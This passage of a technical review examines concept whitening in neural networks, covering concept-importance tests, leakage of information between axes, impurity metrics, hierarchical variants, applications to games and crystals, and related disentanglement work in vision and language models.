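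The paper's authors judged the images themselves and ran no user study to test whether the named axes help other people predict a network's answers or find its mistakes. This is a notable gap for a method meant to help people understand networks. Zhou and colleagues had already used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to evaluate IBD's explanations in 2018.

### Concept importance

None of the tests so far measures whether the network uses a named axis. For that, Chen and colleagues shuffle the values on axis j among the test images, leave all the other axes alone, and see how much the loss grows:

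CIⱼ = (loss after shuffling axis j) / (original loss).

They adapted this measure from the "model reliance" of Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. A value of 1 means the shuffling did not change the loss, and a value of 2 means it doubled the loss. The loss can cover all classes or only one, such as "bedroom" against everything else.

At layer 16 of ResNet18, the results for single classes match common sense. The "airplane" axis matters for "airfield" but has an importance near 1 for "bedroom". This is the paper's most direct evidence on the central question, because it shows that the later layers use the information on these axes.

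Because layer 16 is close to the output and the network has to recognise bedrooms, the direction that responds most to beds may also respond to bedrooms in general, including the lamps and curtains. Shuffling the axis would remove all of that information together, so the test does not show that the network uses the concept in the axis's name.

A low value is also ambiguous, because uncorrelated axes can still share information about beds. Shuffling the "bed" axis may therefore do little harm even if the network relies on beds.

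The ratio also makes it hard to compare classes. If shuffling raises one class's loss from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 1.00 to 1.10, both losses rise by 0.10, but the importance is 2 for the first class and 1.1 for the second. Comparing several axes for the same class avoids this problem, because the original loss is the same for all of them.

### Skin lesions and axis 76

In the paper's one medical test, the network had to decide whether skin lesions were malignant, using 9,058 images from the ISIC archive. Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, because the two classes differ in size. A standard ResNet18 reached 71.65%, and concept whitening averaged 72.26% across the layers where they placed it.

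They suggest that whitening may have improved the result by acting as a regularizer, which limits overfitting. That is possible, but the test set has only about 1,800 images, so chance alone can change an accuracy score by about a percentage point. It is safer to conclude that concept whitening did not reduce accuracy here.

The two concepts were "age < 20" and "size ≥ 10 mm", chosen because the archive had the necessary information. Neither is an ideal test of a visual concept, especially age, which an image can reveal only indirectly. The "age < 20" axis was purer than the other methods' concept vectors, but all the methods were about equal for "size ≥ 10 mm".

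At layer 16, the age axis had a concept importance of about 1, so the network made little or no use of it. The size axis ranked near the third quartile of the 512 axes, so roughly 128 axes mattered more. The most important was axis 76, which had no assigned concept.

Chen and colleagues looked at the ten images that score highest on axis 76 and at the regions that most affect the score. Compared with six other axes, axis 76 "seems to more consistently focus on the borders of the lesions". They propose that physicians label irregular borders, so that a later network could have an axis for them and its importance could be measured.

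Duke Today described the result more confidently, reporting that the network appeared to have formed a concept of "irregular border" on its own. It quoted Rudin as saying that the method had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset". In their talk slides, Chen and colleagues add that doctors agree with the order "boundary > size > age".

Medical practice makes the idea plausible. The seven-point checklist for suspected melanoma gives two points for an irregular shape or border and one for a diameter of at least 7 mm (Congdon and Davis, 2023, *A systematic review of the frequency of features of the seven‐point checklist*). But an axis that depends on the edge of a lesion could be responding to the lesion's size or its contrast with the surrounding skin rather than to an irregular outline, and ten images without border labels aren't enough to tell which. Axis 76 also had no concept examples to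 fix its direction, so another training run might spread the same information over several axes.

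## Independent tests of the axes, and later versions of the method

Chen and colleagues reduced every feature map to an activation value before they measured its purity, so their tests could not detect any other information in the map. Two independent groups have since looked for it.

### Reading other concepts from a named axis

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on the MNIST digits 1 to 6 to decide whether a digit is below 4. They replaced the last batch normalization layer with a concept whitening layer, assigned one of its eight axes to "is a 1" and another to "is a 2", and left the other six unassigned.

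In most runs, only one of the two concepts reached an AUC above 0.8. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore report a run in which both exceeded 0.9 and which passed the original paper's checks on correlation and on similarity between concepts. They then gave the feature map of a single axis to a second small network and trained it to recognise 1s, 2s and 3s. This network was over 95% accurate with any of the eight axes, named or not. For comparison, if the six digits are equally common, always answering "not a 2" is right 83% of the time.

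The final layer's weights were also misleading. The digits 1 and 2 matter equally to the task, but the "1" axis had a weight of 0.874 and the "2" axis a weight of 0.056. Anyone who took these weights as measures of importance would conclude that the network almost ignores 2s, although the six unnamed axes could also be carrying information about them.

One cause of the leakage is that a feature map contains information that its activation value doesn't. Two maps can have the same activation value even if one responds strongly at the top and the other at the bottom. A later convolution can use that difference, but an AUC computed from activation values can't reveal it.

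The other cause is that uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. Suppose axis u takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and axis v always equals u². Their covariance is the average of u³ minus the product of their averages, which is 0 − 0 × ⅔ = 0. Whitening therefore has no correlation to remove, even though u determines v. If v is high exactly when a picture contains a bed, later layers can detect beds from the absolute value of u, without using v.

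The difference between maps and activation values matters less in this network than in most. After concept whitening, the network max-pools each map and averages the result, so its final layer receives roughly the activation value. The maps contained information about all three digits, but this classifier could not have used most of it. In a ResNet with concept whitening at an early or middle layer, many later convolutions receive the whole map.

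Concept bottleneck models can leak information about a task through their concept scores even when the concepts are irrelevant to it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one to score digits as "4" or "5" on data that contained neither, and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. It reached 69% accuracy, though the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%. Each score depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance also reveals something about what else the image shows.

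In another of their tests, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had labels for only two. The two named values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third value with no assigned concept reduced the AUC only to about 0.69, and that value did not reliably represent the missing concept. The unnamed axes of concept whitening likewise do nothing to keep other information off the named ones.

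### A score for impurity

An axis can legitimately carry some information about other concepts. A digit that is a 1 can't be a 2, so even a perfect "is a 1" label predicts "is a 2" with an AUC of 0.6 if the six digits are equally common. The oracle impurity score in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) allows for this.

For each pair of concepts i and j, they train a small network to predict the true label of j from what the model has learned for i, and record the AUC as Aᵢⱼ. They then predict j from the true label of i and record that AUC as Bᵢⱼ. With k concepts, the score is

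(2/k) · √(Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)²).

A score of 0 means that the learned concepts predict one another exactly as well as the true labels do, and the maximum is 1. If two concepts are independent, the true label of each predicts itself with an AUC of 1 and the other with an AUC of 0.5. If the learned concepts instead predict themselves with an AUC of 0.95 and each other with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.7, the differences are 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is 0.37.

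Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used three synthetic datasets, for which they knew every concept exactly:

- a table of seven numbers computed from three hidden variables, where the concepts are the signs of those variables
- dSprites, which has small grayscale pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart, with concepts for shape, size, rotation and position
- 3dshapes, which has colored scenes with one solid object, and concepts for three colors, size, shape and viewing angle

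Each dataset came in one version with independent concepts and another with strongly related ones. Concept bottleneck models had the lowest impurity throughout. Concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that learn without concept labels. This comparison used pooled activation values for concept whitening, which favored it because whole feature maps were more impure.

The score counts missing information as well as extra information, so an axis that never aligned with its concept also raises the score. Most of the runs by Mahinpei and colleagues aligned only one of two concepts, so poor alignment may explain part of the result. In dSprites, two of the five concepts are the shape's horizontal and vertical position, which an activation value represents poorly because it averages over positions. This problem does not affect 3dshapes, which has no position concepts.

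Chen and colleagues never claimed that their layer keeps other information off a named axis, but the results do contradict the stronger claim in Rudin's survey that the layer can "fully disentangle" chosen concepts. Both evaluations used small networks, with eight axes in one and 64 in the image tests of the other, and neither used photographs, so they do not show how much information leaks in a ResNet with 512 axes. However, the causes of leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues identified do not depend on network size.

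### Concepts that belong together

Whitening has a different problem when the concepts are correlated, as they often are in practice. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that many concept labels in a standard collection of bird photographs are highly correlated.

Suppose 30% of the images in a collection show apples and 10% show Melrose apples. The labels "apple" and "Melrose" then have a correlation of 0.51, but whitening requires their axes to have a correlation of 0. Even with perfect features, the axes can't both match their labels exactly. If both axes match their labels equally well, each can reach a correlation of at most 0.96 with its label, which is a small loss. For two labels with a correlation of 0.9, the limit falls to 0.85.

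Chen and colleagues proposed grouping related concepts and decorrelating only the groups from one another. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead arranges the concepts in a tree. Its dataset has 9,173 farm images in 21 classes, with "Melrose" and "Fuji" under "apple", for example.

They changed the objective for the rotation matrix Q so that it also counts how highly a parent concept's examples score on the axes of its children. They also added a loss that pushes siblings such as Melrose and Fuji at least a set distance apart, while keeping them closer to each other than to their "cousins" under another parent. The added loss is the more important change because it lets the concept labels train the network's features and not just the rotation.

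The ordinary layer did badly on this dataset. When Dai and colleagues plotted the images by their similarity to "Melrose" and to "Fuji", nearly all of them fell in one corner. At layer 4, an early layer, the five images that scored highest on the "Melrose" axis were all weeds. The hierarchical version separated the two kinds of apple and found the right images at that layer.

Average accuracy with ResNet50 was 69.49%, against 69.25% for the ordinary layer. Results varied by more than three points between runs, so this gap is not evidence of a real difference. The evidence for better axes consists mostly of plots and top-scoring images for a few concepts. Dai and colleagues did not test whether a second network could still read "Fuji" from the feature map of the "Melrose" axis.

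### Uses beyond image classification

Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, used concept whitening to predict where people playing a search-and-rescue mission in the video game Minecraft would go next. The network received a map of what each player probably believed about the building. The ten concepts covered the time elapsed, what the experimenters had told the player, and whether a door or a victim was in view.

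| Concepts on named axes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No concept whitening | 73.0% |
| All ten | 84.0% |
| Seven, without the player's knowledge | 69.2% |
| Three, without knowledge or time | 41.2% |

Oguntola and colleagues conclude that well-chosen concepts improve prediction and poorly chosen ones harm it. I doubt this explains such large differences. The whitening is the same with ten concepts as with three, and the unnamed axes still carry the rest of the information. The rotation can affect training, but a fall from 84% to 41% also suggests that training was unstable. The test set contained only 15 of the 75 recorded missions, and the paper gives one accuracy for each setting.

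In a further test, a simple decision tree used only the concept activations to predict whether the network would choose a door, a critically injured victim or another victim, and it was right 93% of the time. The axes therefore carry much of the information needed to predict the network's choice. But the test does not show that the network uses them, because the later layers could get the same information from other axes. Oguntola and colleagues also treat a concept's activation as its importance to a prediction, though activation measures only how strongly an axis responds.

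Researchers have also applied the method to graph networks, which represent a molecule or crystal as atoms joined by links. Proietti and colleagues adapted it for drug discovery in 2024, and *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* builds on their code. Delafossites are layered compounds of two metals and an element such as oxygen or sulfur. The concepts in the delafossite paper are physical quantities, such as the angles between atoms, and training adds a weighted concept loss to the classification loss.

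The first task was to identify how the layers of a crystal are stacked, using 33,520 computed structures. Concept whitening reached 84.94% accuracy and batch normalization 85.58%. The researchers consider concept whitening more robust, partly because its accuracy stayed between 81% and 85% as they varied the weight of the concept loss. The batch normalization network fell to about 68% at a very small weight. That fall is odd, because a smaller concept weight should make the network behave more like an ordinary classifier. It may reflect a problem with that training run more than a benefit of whitening.

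The second task was to predict magnetic order, and the network reached 82.6% accuracy. Between 73% and 91% of the structures are non-magnetic, depending on how they are stacked, so if the test set was similar, always answering "non-magnetic" would have done nearly as well.

The fit between axes and concepts was moderate. R², the share of a quantity's variation that an axis accounts for, was about 0.6 for the number of electrons in each metal's d-shell, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best of the measures of magnetic coupling between atoms. The d-shell result is surprisingly low, since the network receives each atom's number of d-electrons as an input. An axis with an R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, so its name describes its values only roughly.

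### Separating concepts after training

Concept directions can also be separated without changing the network. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, present this as an alternative to methods such as concept whitening that act during training. They start with a concept vector for each of 40 attributes in a collection of celebrity faces. Neckties and mustaches often appear together in these photographs, so their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers then adjust all the vectors together and add a penalty,

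α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where the rows of C are the concept vectors and α sets the strength of the penalty. For vectors of length 1, this is α times the sum of the squared cosine similarities between different vectors.

The vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal with little loss of average AUC, although some concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect. If α was too large, the AUC fell sharply because the vectors were orthogonal but no longer matched their concepts.

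Erogullari and colleagues also tested whether the adjusted vectors allow more precise changes. In an image generator, moving along the original "necktie" vector added a mustache and glasses as well as a tie, while the adjusted vector added mainly the tie. In another test, they printed a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut. Removing the original timestamp vector from the latent space reduced accuracy on unmarked photographs, because it also removed useful information. Removing the adjusted vector made the network more robust to timestamps with less loss of accuracy.

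Vectors can be orthogonal even when the values along them are correlated. In the earlier worked example, with variances of 5 and a covariance of 3, the two original channels are at right angles, but their values have a correlation of 0.6. Concept whitening removes that correlation, but the penalty on concept vectors does not. Changing one attribute at a time requires an effect on the output that is limited to one concept, and neither orthogonality nor lack of correlation guarantees this.

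Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. By the usual measures the features were well separated, and most predicted only one concept.

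Mueller and colleagues then raised the feature most closely associated with a concept and measured the changes in all the concepts at the model's final layer. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the autoencoders and models they tested, so the unintended changes together were usually larger than the intended one. Raising two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other, but each still changed several concepts. The experiment did not include concept whitening, but it gives a reason not to assume that a network uses concepts separately just because they have separate axes.

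A concept can also be present in more than one place. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measure how well classifiers can identify a concept from the subspace assigned to it and from everything outside that subspace. They also measure how much information the subspace contains about other concepts, and how much removing the subspace damages those concepts.

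They applied these measures to gender in the language model BERT, using short biographies. An ordinary linear classifier and LEACE, a concept-erasure method that also relies on whitening, each found a subspace where gender was as easy to identify as in the whole latent space. But gender was still easy to identify outside the linear classifier's subspace and almost undetectable outside LEACE's. Testing only inside each subspace would have missed this difference.

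The AUC of a "bed" axis is a test of that restricted kind. Testing whether the axis contains all of a layer's information about beds would require removing it and training a new classifier to detect beds from the other 511 axes.
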